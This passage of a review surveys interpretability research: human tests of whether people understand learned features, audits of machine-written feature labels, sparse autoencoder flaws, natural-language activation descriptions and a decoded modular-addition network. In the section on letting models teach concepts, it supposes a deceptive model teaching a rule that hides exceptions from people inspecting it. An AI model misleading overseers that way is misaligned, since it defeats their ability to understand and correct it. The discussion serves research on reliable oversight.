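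These patterns fit the definition of an alien abstraction better than anything else in this section, because the network relies on them, they predict real categories, and people have no concept that corresponds to them. People may still be able to understand them. In the 10,000-pixel example, anyone could follow the rule and apply it with a computer, even though they would never see the pattern by looking. A real network's patterns are probably much messier, and may have no description as short as that rule.

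### Whether people sense these patterns at all

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether people respond to adversarial images at all as neural networks do. *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, from 2019, found that people could often guess which label a machine had given an image designed to fool it. A year later, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributed most of this to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answer options, people agreed with the networks barely more often than chance.

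Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues used a more sensitive test in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two altered copies of a photograph, such as one of a bus, and asked which looked more like a cat. People had to choose even though neither copy looked anything like a cat. They were slightly more likely than chance to pick the copy that would push a classifier towards "cat", even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

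Human vision therefore responds weakly to some of the same patterns that classifiers do. That makes the patterns a little less alien, but it is far from understanding them. The effect appears only in the average over many choices, and it doesn't help anyone describe a pattern or predict how a classifier will respond to a new image.

### Race in X-rays and sex in retinal photographs

Medical images provide two examples that don't involve an adversary. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99, although doctors generally can't tell a patient's race from the same images. The score is the chance that a network ranks a random pair of patients, one from each group, in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions from body mass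 index alone scored 0.55, and predictions from the pattern of diseases scored 0.61, so neither explains the result. The networks could still predict race after the researchers filtered the images until people could hardly see anything in them.

Networks may recognize race in chest x-rays partly from how the images were taken, rather than from patients' bodies. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that predictions of race shifted with technical settings such as contrast and field of view. If hospitals or machines that serve different groups use different settings, a network can learn to associate those settings with race. This concept would be easy for people to understand, and it matters because a network that picks up such cues might also use them in its diagnoses. When Lotter reduced the influence of these settings, the networks'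 tendency to miss disease more often in some groups fell.

Poplin and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a network that could tell men's retinas from women's in photographs with a score of 0.97. Eye doctors had not known this was possible. To learn which features such a network uses, Delavari and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained their own and studied maps of the regions that influenced its answers. From these they listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine held up on a new set of photographs, and five of those held up on another. In men, for example, the area around the optic nerve is darker, and the blood vessels are longer and have more branches.

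The researchers then taught these five differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the doctors did no better than chance or than people without medical training. Afterwards, they improved by more than two and a half standard deviations. The five differences may not be everything the network uses, but doctors who had looked at retinas for years without noticing any of them could learn to see them once someone described them.

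## Experiments that test whether people understand a learned feature

The ophthalmologists had a description to learn from, but most learned features come with only a record of which inputs activate them. To test whether a person understands such a feature, researchers show them some inputs that activate it strongly, then ask which of several new inputs also activates it strongly.

### From word lists to photographs

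The design comes from research on topic models, programs that sort the vocabulary of a document collection into themes. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) mixed the five most probable words of a topic with an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and asked people to find it. Most people immediately pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If people can't see what a topic's words have in common, they have to guess, and they are right one time in six.

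Eight paid online workers judged each list. For one topic about politics, seven of the eight chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the program had put that word in the topic. The program that usually predicted new text best also had the topics that people found hardest. Chang and colleagues suggest that, because this program also learns which topics go together, its intruders may have come from closely related topics, which would make them harder to spot. The result would also be expected if better predictors move beyond human concepts.

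*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) classes the intruder test as a form of forward simulation, in which a person predicts what a model will do. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) applied forward simulation to units inside InceptionV1, each of which responds to one pattern anywhere in the picture. Participants saw the nine photographs that activated a unit most and the nine that activated it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to say which would activate the unit strongly.

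Ten people got 92% right, where guessing would give 50%. They got 82% right when the examples were artificial images generated to excite the unit, like those for the cat-and-car neuron. Without examples, people did little better than chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about such networks did no better than those who didn't.

Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could because they wanted an upper limit on how much the images help. This makes it a lenient test of understanding, since someone who thinks a unit detects dogs, when it actually detects fur, will still choose correctly between a photo of a spaniel and a photo of an empty sky.

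### Larger and newer vision models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the same test on nine models. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 responses passed the quality checks. The models had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and training sets of 1 million to 400 million images.

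People scored about 80% on every model when the examples were real photographs. No model was easier to understand than InceptionV1, the oldest of the nine, and the newest designs were slightly harder. Models whose decisions were more like people's were no easier to understand. These results count against the rising part of Olah's curve, but only for single units. Because of superposition, a model could have features that people would easily understand but spread each one over many confusing units.

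The 80% is also less impressive because it came from tests with extreme photographs. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme ones. Scores fell sharply, and with artificial images as examples they fell almost to chance. Even in the mildest version, the "strong" photograph activated the unit more than 99% of the collection did. But in a collection of a million photographs, about 10,000 would activate the unit more strongly still, and participants saw only the top nine, which may not have taught them to recognize weaker examples.

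The harder question would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its strongest and to something else at lower levels. The researchers found no sign of separate clusters in the activations, which tapered off smoothly, but that doesn't rule out a gradual change in what the unit responds to. Either way, people had not learned from the strongest examples how the unit behaves in general.

### A stand-in for human judges

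Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. A follow-up by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaces the people with a program. It uses an existing measure of how similar two images look, which other researchers had fitted to human judgments. The program compares each of the two new photographs with the examples and estimates the probability of a correct choice as

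$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)}}$$

Here $\Delta_+$ is how much more the correct photograph resembles the strongly activating examples than the weakly activating ones, $\Delta_-$ is the same quantity for the other photograph, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small sample of human scores. If the two photographs resemble the examples equally, $p$ is 0.5. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such questions.

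The program's scores closely matched people's, with a correlation of 0.98 across models and 0.80 across single units. Noise in the human scores limits the correlation across single units to at most about 0.82. The researchers then used the program to pick the units in two networks that it predicted people would find easiest and hardest, and tested these on 236 new participants. Their scores matched the predictions.

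Using a program as the judge let the researchers score more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. When they tracked a single network during training, its score peaked after one pass through the data, then fell while its accuracy rose. They suggest that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to understand.

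This is better evidence than Olah's sketch for the claim that capable models become harder to understand, but it has two weaknesses. The program judges whether images look alike, so it could give a low score to a unit that responds to cakes, rings and veils, though a person might think of weddings. The researchers have checked it against people on only nine models, so nobody knows whether it makes this mistake more often with the most accurate models. A high score also doesn't mean that a unit is useful. The network scored above chance even before training, apparently because many of its random units responded to colour.

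### Features of language models

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, applied the intruder test to sparse autoencoders. They used 56 dictionary entries from a language model with 135 million parameters. Each question showed five short passages: four that activated the entry about equally strongly and one, the intruder, that didn't activate it at all. Highlighting marked the words on which the entry was active, and random words in the intruder.

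People found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations, they found it 78% of the time. They scored over 80% on a third of the entries and under 30% on one in seven. The participants were the authors, who knew the design and had good reason to try hard, so other readers might do worse.

Nobody had to describe the feature. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if people can intuitively tell which passages activate it, much as a listener may recognise Chopin without being able to say how. This standard seems right for predicting when a feature will activate, but a person with only an intuition can't pass it on to a colleague or check it against the network's workings.

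Paulo and Belrose also gave the test to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its scores for the entries were mostly lower than the human scores but correlated with them at 0.85. They take this as good news because it suggests that the model wasn't finding convoluted patterns that people miss. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, and today's models might do better than people. If a model reliably found the intruder for some features when people didn't, those features would be a good place to look for alien abstractions.

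Before anyone draws that conclusion, they should check whether the machine judge is relying on a shortcut. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the intruder test to a model that predicts protein structures. The machine judge was right 48% of the time when the intruder had an unusual number of highlighted positions and only 32% of the time otherwise, so it was partly relying on the number of highlights. People could use similar shortcuts in Paulo and Belrose's version, where randomly placed highlights may look more scattered than real ones. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes related shortcuts in the data that researchers use to grade machine-written labels.

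Other recent work lets people explore features without testing whether they understand them. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants in two-hour video calls spent 30 minutes looking through the features of a model that sorts news articles. The researchers asked open questions, such as which features went with the model's mistakes. This is a good way to find out whether a tool is helpful, but participants can end up confident in a mistaken idea of what a feature means.

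### What a score of 80% can hide

Suppose a language model has a feature that is active on threats. A woman studies some examples, then classifies 1,000 new messages, half of which activate the feature, and gets 800 right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, measures how useful an explanation is by

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

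She would have got about half right by guessing, so the examples raised her score by about 30 percentage points. If only 200 of the messages had activated the feature, she could have scored 80% by answering "no" every time, so the same score would have been no evidence that the examples had helped.

Her 200 mistakes may be random slips. If so, a majority vote among five people like her would be right 94% of the time, as long as their mistakes were independent.

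Her errors may also follow a pattern. Suppose 300 of the 500 active messages are open threats and the other 200 are veiled, like "Lovely shop. Shame if it burned down." If she thinks the feature means open threats, she gets every veiled threat wrong and everything else right. She still scores 80%, but she misses 40% of the messages that activate the feature. A vote doesn't help, because everyone who learned the same rule makes the same mistakes.

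Some of her correct answers may be luck. If a person knows the answer in a share $k$ of cases and otherwise guesses among $m$ options, the expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

If a participant guesses whenever she doesn't know the answer, a score of 80% with two options means she knew only 60% of the answers. The same correction for guessing turns the 65% in Paulo and Belrose's test, which had five options, into 56%. People therefore did about as well on the language model's features as on the vision models' units, although the raw scores look far apart.

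Real use is harder still, because most features are rarely active. Suppose this one is active on one message in 1,000, and she misjudges 20% of the messages that activate it and 20% of those that don't. In 100,000 messages, she will catch 80 of the 100 that activate it, but she will also flag 19,980 that don't. Only about one in 250 of the messages she flags will actually activate the feature.

The missing 20% could also reflect an alien abstraction, since a human concept might match the model's on ordinary cases and differ on the rest. To check, researchers could collect the inputs that most people get wrong and look for something those inputs have in common. In the veiled threats example, they would soon find it, and scores would rise once they corrected the description. If no correction helped, people might be able to grasp the concept only roughly.

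### Letting the model teach

In all these tests the learner gets a fixed set of examples and can't ask about them. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the model teach its concept in conversation. The model would work out what the person already knows, choose examples to suit them, and quiz them to find gaps.

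The person then takes a prediction test. Kim and colleagues describe a concept as a function $f$ that assigns a value $c = f(x, y)$ to an input $x$ and an output $y$. The person predicts $c$ for new cases, and the score is how often the predictions are right. For instance, the concept could be whether a model rates an answer as good. The model's explanation might be that it rates flowery language highly, and the person would then predict its ratings of new answers. The concept could also be whether a particular neuron is active, or a chess strategy that no person knows. When nobody can compute the right value, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring a practical result, such as whether a chess player's rating rises.

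They propose this but report no trial of it. They acknowledge that models have little insight into the causes of their own behavior, so even an honest model may teach the wrong rule. The prediction test protects well against this, because a persuasive but false lesson leads to a low score.

A deceptive model is harder to guard against because it could teach a rule that works on ordinary cases and leave out the exceptions. For instance, it could have taught the woman only about open threats. Kim and colleagues concede that their method may miss important behaviour in such models, and they prefer direct inspection when the stakes are high. If researchers do use the method, they should at least choose the test cases themselves and include many rare ones.

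The conversations would also be expensive and hard to repeat, since every learner asks different questions. Kim and colleagues suggest developing the method with language models in place of human learners. That would save money, but a concept that one model can teach another may still be too hard for a person to learn.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters without conversation. The players solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards, and all four improved. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. With only about four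 puzzles per concept before and after, a change on any single concept could easily be luck. Without a comparison group, the trial also could not show whether the players had simply learned to expect strange moves. The researchers had discarded over 97% of their candidate concepts while selecting ones that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn. The trial therefore suggests that people can learn some of a superhuman program's concepts, but it does not show what share they can learn.

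### When people fail to learn

A low score is weak evidence that people can't understand a feature, because these tests give them very little chance to learn it. In the study of nine vision models, each participant saw 18 example images for a unit and answered only one question about it. They found out whether they were right, but couldn't apply that feedback to another question about the same unit. A beginner shown nine photographs of chiffchaffs and nine of willow warblers would probably do little better than guess on the next one, although experienced birdwatchers can tell the two species apart.

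The choice of participants also matters. Experts had no advantage in Borowski and colleagues' experiment, but their expertise was in neural networks, and the photographs mostly showed things that anyone would recognise. A fair test of a feature in a protein model needs a biochemist, because a crowd worker's failure to understand the feature is almost no evidence that people can't understand it.

Scores can also fail to reflect what people have learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the chess study, reports that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then played another, which counted as wrong. One player solved a puzzle before the lesson and then missed AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle on the same concept. The researchers thought the concept might just need more examples.

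To argue that people can't learn a feature, researchers would need to train suitable experts for weeks or months, try several teaching methods, and show that the experts' scores stopped rising well short of the maximum. They would also need to give the same examples to a machine learner. If it also failed, the examples might not contain enough information. If it succeeded, the problem would more likely be the human learners or the teaching methods.

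## Audits of the words used to label learned features

A dictionary can contain millions of features, too many to test each one on people, so researchers have language models write the labels. Most people who inspect a model read only these labels, so a wrong one can mislead them about whether a concept is familiar or strange.

### How a feature gets its label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method for labelling neurons and scoring the labels, and applied it to GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps. A program runs the model on a large body of text and finds the five 64-token excerpts that activate a neuron most. GPT-4 reads these excerpts, along with the activation at each token, and proposes a phrase to label what the neuron responds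 to. GPT-4 then predicts the neuron's activations from the label alone. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 means they rise and fall exactly in step and 0 means they are unrelated.

OpenAI released GPT-4's labels for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. A label can score poorly because the neuron mixes several features, because GPT-4 missed a pattern, or because the neuron represents a single concept that people don't understand or have words for. OpenAI mentions this last possibility, but the scores don't distinguish it from the others. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did, and scores rose when GPT-4 thought up counterexamples and revised its labels, so at least some of the low scores came from poor labelling.

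Researchers now label the features of sparse autoencoders in much the same way, often with scoring that takes less compute. In one method, a judge model reads the label and tries to pick out the passages that activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) also describes a check in which a model writes new passages to fit the label and researchers measure whether those passages activate the feature.

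### How a label can seem right and be wrong

Suppose a feature's five strongest excerpts are all recipes, and GPT-4 labels it "cooking". In a collection of 100,000 passages, 500 are about cooking, the feature is active on 400, and 300 are in both groups. The label's precision is the share of the passages it fits that activate the feature, and its recall is the share of the feature's active passages that it fits:

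$$\text{precision} = \frac{300}{500} = 60\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{300}{400} = 75\%$$

A feature labeled "cooking" doesn't activate on 200 cooking passages, all of them restaurant reviews, but does activate on 100 other passages, which are instructions for making soap and mixing paint. The feature responds to instructions for mixing things, and recipes are the most common kind. The label is both too broad and too narrow, yet it matches the feature's activity on 99.7% of all passages because most passages involve neither cooking nor mixing instructions.

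Psychologists met a similar problem with factor analysis, a method that explains people's scores on many tests by a few hidden quantities. A researcher looks at the tests that a factor affects most, perhaps vocabulary and reading, and names it "verbal ability". The name makes it easy to talk as if the study had discovered verbal ability. In 1983 the psychologist Norman Cliff called this the nominalistic fallacy, the mistake of thinking that we understand something because we have named it. The factors also aren't unique, because rotating them gives another set that fits the scores equally well and would probably get different names.

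### Audits of single neurons

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. In text from a question-and-answer website, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages it seemed to respond to historical events, or to sentences that open with a date, and in novels to people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only one of these collections could have labeled the neuron with confidence. Across four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

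Two annotators also looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and in 14% of the sets chosen at random, but they also found one in 82% of the sets that lay furthest along a random direction. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to have something in common. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction for anything.

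One remedy is to test labels on more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does this and also argues that neurons that predict one particular next word should behave more consistently than most. It acknowledges that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly could still all come from one kind of text. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) recommends explaining a neuron's whole range of activation, because explanations based only on its strongest examples are easy to manipulate.

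Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited the GPT-2 XL labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them in sentences, and the researchers checked whether these activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for other words and phrases that activated it. The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate on one mention of Thursday, but did activate on part of a sentence about Philadelphia.

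The original score misses such errors because it uses only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the score can reveal this only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of that is

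$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

The audit's measure of recall is a little too strict because it counts any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI claimed only that the best labels account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. The real labels do contain information, since labels assigned to the wrong neurons made no correct predictions. But a user who relied on the real labels would often be wrong, even for the best-scoring half a percent of neurons.

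Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If some neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks of this kind, replacing the activations of neurons chosen by their labels had no more effect than doing so for neurons chosen at random, and much less than for neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough, which suggests that part of the problem is labelling individual neurons at all.

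Ordinary language also makes labels ambiguous. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL labels contain the words "related to" or similar wording, as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". "Related food items" could mean all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. Two people could read this label and make opposite predictions about the same passage, while both think they understand the label.

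### Absorption

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the concepts mixed together in single neurons, but they introduce an error of their own. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found dictionary entries that seem to represent a simple concept but fail to activate in some cases where it obviously applies. The penalty that keeps the scores sparse causes these failures.

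Suppose a model encodes "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as perpendicular directions of length 1. If an autoencoder has one entry for each direction, both entries must score 1 on the word "short", for a total of 2. But the autoencoder could instead point its "short" entry halfway between the two directions. That entry alone would then reconstruct the activations perfectly, with a score of √2, or about 1.4. Training penalises the total score, so it favours the lower one. The "short" entry then absorbs part of the "starts with S" entry, which scores 0 on "short" even though the word starts with S.

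Absorption happens whenever one feature occurs only together with a more general one. In a small simulation with four planted features, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when one feature depended on another.

The researchers then examined dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One entry detected words that start with S fairly well, but it did not activate on "short". A separate entry for "short" activated instead, and its direction had a small "starts with S" component. When the researchers removed that component, switching off the "short" entry no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their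 count leaves out milder cases, in which the general entry still activates, but only weakly. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, reports that these cases are frequent.

The dictionary's "starts with S" entry covers most S-words but leaves out a few, such as "short". These gaps come from the dictionary, since the model could still tell that "short" starts with S, and so could a simple classifier trained on the same activations. Someone who studied only this entry might wrongly conclude that the model has a peculiar concept that excludes a few S-words for no reason. Researchers who think they have found an alien abstraction should therefore check whether other entries account for the missing cases.

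### Random networks and random starts

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on both trained language models and models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether highlighted words activated that feature. For larger models, the labels from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that replaced each word's input vector with fresh random noise every time the word appeared.

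The labels for the random networks may well be accurate. A random network still processes the word "and" in a similar way each time, so a dictionary can have an entry for it, correctly labeled "the word *and*". Heap and colleagues found that entries from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues recommend always comparing a dictionary with one from a random network and measuring how abstract its features are. In small models, the scores did separate trained networks from random ones, as Bricken and colleagues had found with a one-layer model.

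The entries in an autoencoder's dictionary also depend on the random numbers that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and varied only those numbers. They counted an entry as shared if its closest match in the other dictionary pointed within about 45 degrees of it. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Two smaller dictionaries for a smaller model shared 42%, and across nine dictionaries for that model, about 35% of entries still appeared in only one.

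Many of the unshared entries had good labels. One detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 out of 1, but the other dictionary had no similar entry. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best defence of the dictionaries in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. The average entry reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, and most entries reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. They used smaller dictionaries and an easier matching rule than Paulo and Belrose did for Llama, so the two results don't conflict.

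Removing the unstable entries also damaged the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones did. The unstable entries were mostly rare and superficial, and 39% of their labels mentioned a substring (a fragment of a word), compared with 11% of the labels for stable entries.

The unstable entries changed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space, so they were not just noise. This is the rotation problem from factor analysis. A position on a map can be described by how far north and east it is, or equally well by how far north-east and south-east. Similarly, if a model's concept takes up a whole plane, each autoencoder can find a different pair of axes for it, and a label for a single axis reflects which pair was found more than it describes the concept. A person might easily understand the plane without being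 able to make sense of any of the axes.

### What the dictionary leaves out

No label can describe the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In 2024, OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-entry dictionary. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In their experiments, Chanin and colleagues add the missing part back so that the model behaves normally.

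Some of what the dictionary misses may be noise, and some may be rare features that a larger dictionary would catch. But a sparse autoencoder can represent things only as sums of directions, and Chanin and colleagues cite a study that could not account for all of the error in that form. If a model had an alien abstraction that could not be expressed as a sum of directions, the dictionary could miss it even if every label were accurate and familiar.

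### Descriptions in free text

Newer methods don't use a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations at a single token and writes a few paragraphs about them. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activations from this text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close. This reward doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of passages. Without that step, some early runs degenerated into garbled text that the reconstructor could still use.

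After training, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations of three Claude models. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely changed the accuracy of the reconstructions, which suggests that the verbaliser wasn't relying on a private code. These results are good evidence that ordinary language can express much of what these layers encode, at least when the models process ordinary text. The other 20–40% could be detail that doesn't fit in a few paragraphs, or something that is hard to put into words.

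Researchers can also use the descriptions to change what a model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended its line with a word such as "mouse" or "house".

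Many of the details in the descriptions are wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking anything important by other means.

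*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four verbalisers that Anthropic had released for open models made errors. A language model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by it. One passage said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave his real name first as Kristopher Ellis and then as two other names.

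However, another language model that read only the descriptions could pick the passage's true continuation out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time. False claims can evidently carry true information. "Kristopher Ellis" is the wrong name, but it conveys that the passage is about a man's real name, which may be enough for the reconstructor. The error rate also measures agreement with the text rather than with the model's computation. A correct statement that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the word had not yet appeared in the text.

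When Lek and colleagues trained their own verbalisers, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate. Lek and colleagues also identified a flaw in the reward. If the activations could point north, south, east or west with equal probability, the description "east or west" would rule out half the possibilities. But the average of east and west is the same as the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best single guess would be no better and the description would receive no reward. When they modified the reward to give credit for ruling out possibilities, most of the gain in usefulness remained and unsupported claims increased less.

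*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) divides verbalisers' errors into lost information and plausible additions. Researchers have to count both, because a verbaliser can seem accurate if it mentions common things often. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether descriptions could identify the word associated with each of several specially trained models. The descriptions rarely included wrong words, except generic ones. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions where it was the wrong answer, so when "book" was the right answer, the method looked better than it was.

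### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose inventing new words for model concepts that existing words don't fit. They argue that people and models divide up the world differently, so existing words will always distort some of a model's concepts. A good new word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

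A language model stores an embedding for each word in its vocabulary and looks it up whenever the word appears. To teach the model a new word, the researchers add an embedding for it and put the word in prompts alongside examples of the responses they want. They then train only the new embedding until the word makes such responses more likely. Because the rest of the model doesn't change, the word has to draw on what the model can already represent. In their first experiments, one new word gave control over the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied.

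In a follow-up later that year, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Geirhos, Kim and a colleague trained new words for other properties, such as flattery and incorrect answers, and asked the model what each word meant. They checked each definition by putting it in a prompt in place of the word and measuring whether it had the same effect, which is a better test than asking whether the definition sounds sensible.

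People already understood the properties in these examples and could pick them out. The experiments therefore show that people can teach a model a word for a human concept, but it is harder for people to learn a word for one of the model's own concepts. A new word would at least let them refer to such a concept and use it to control the model before they understood it. To show that they understood it, they would have to predict when it applies and measure the precision and recall of their predictions, as for any other label.

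Some of the model's definitions contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that seem to a person unrelated to the property but affect the model in much the same way as the new word. This suggests a risk for automated labelling, where one language model writes the label and another scores it. A phrase could have the same effect on both models but mean something quite different to a person, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the label will help a human reader.

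## Networks whose workings have been decoded in full or in part

Accurate labels for every feature would not be enough to show how a network gets from its input to its answer. Researchers have worked this out for several small networks and, less completely, for a few narrow abilities of language models. The networks' methods were often unexpected, but people could follow them.

### Addition on a clock face

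On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. This is addition modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

The network first memorised the training pairs. After thousands more passes through the data, its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

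The method is easiest to see on the 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. The number 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network then gives every possible answer $c$ a score and picks the highest:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers and $w$ is the angle for one hour. For $c = 2$, the angle is a full turn and the score is 1, the maximum. The answer 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1. The network never handles the angles themselves. It stores the sine and cosine of each input's angle and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

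$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

With 113 hours, the positions are only 3.2 degrees apart, so on any one circle the best wrong answer scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network therefore uses five circles. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14 places round the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places round the others. Numbers close together on one circle are usually far apart on another. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

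Nanda and colleagues tested this account thoroughly. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network's errors much larger, while removing everything else made them smaller. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with simple trigonometric formulas, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

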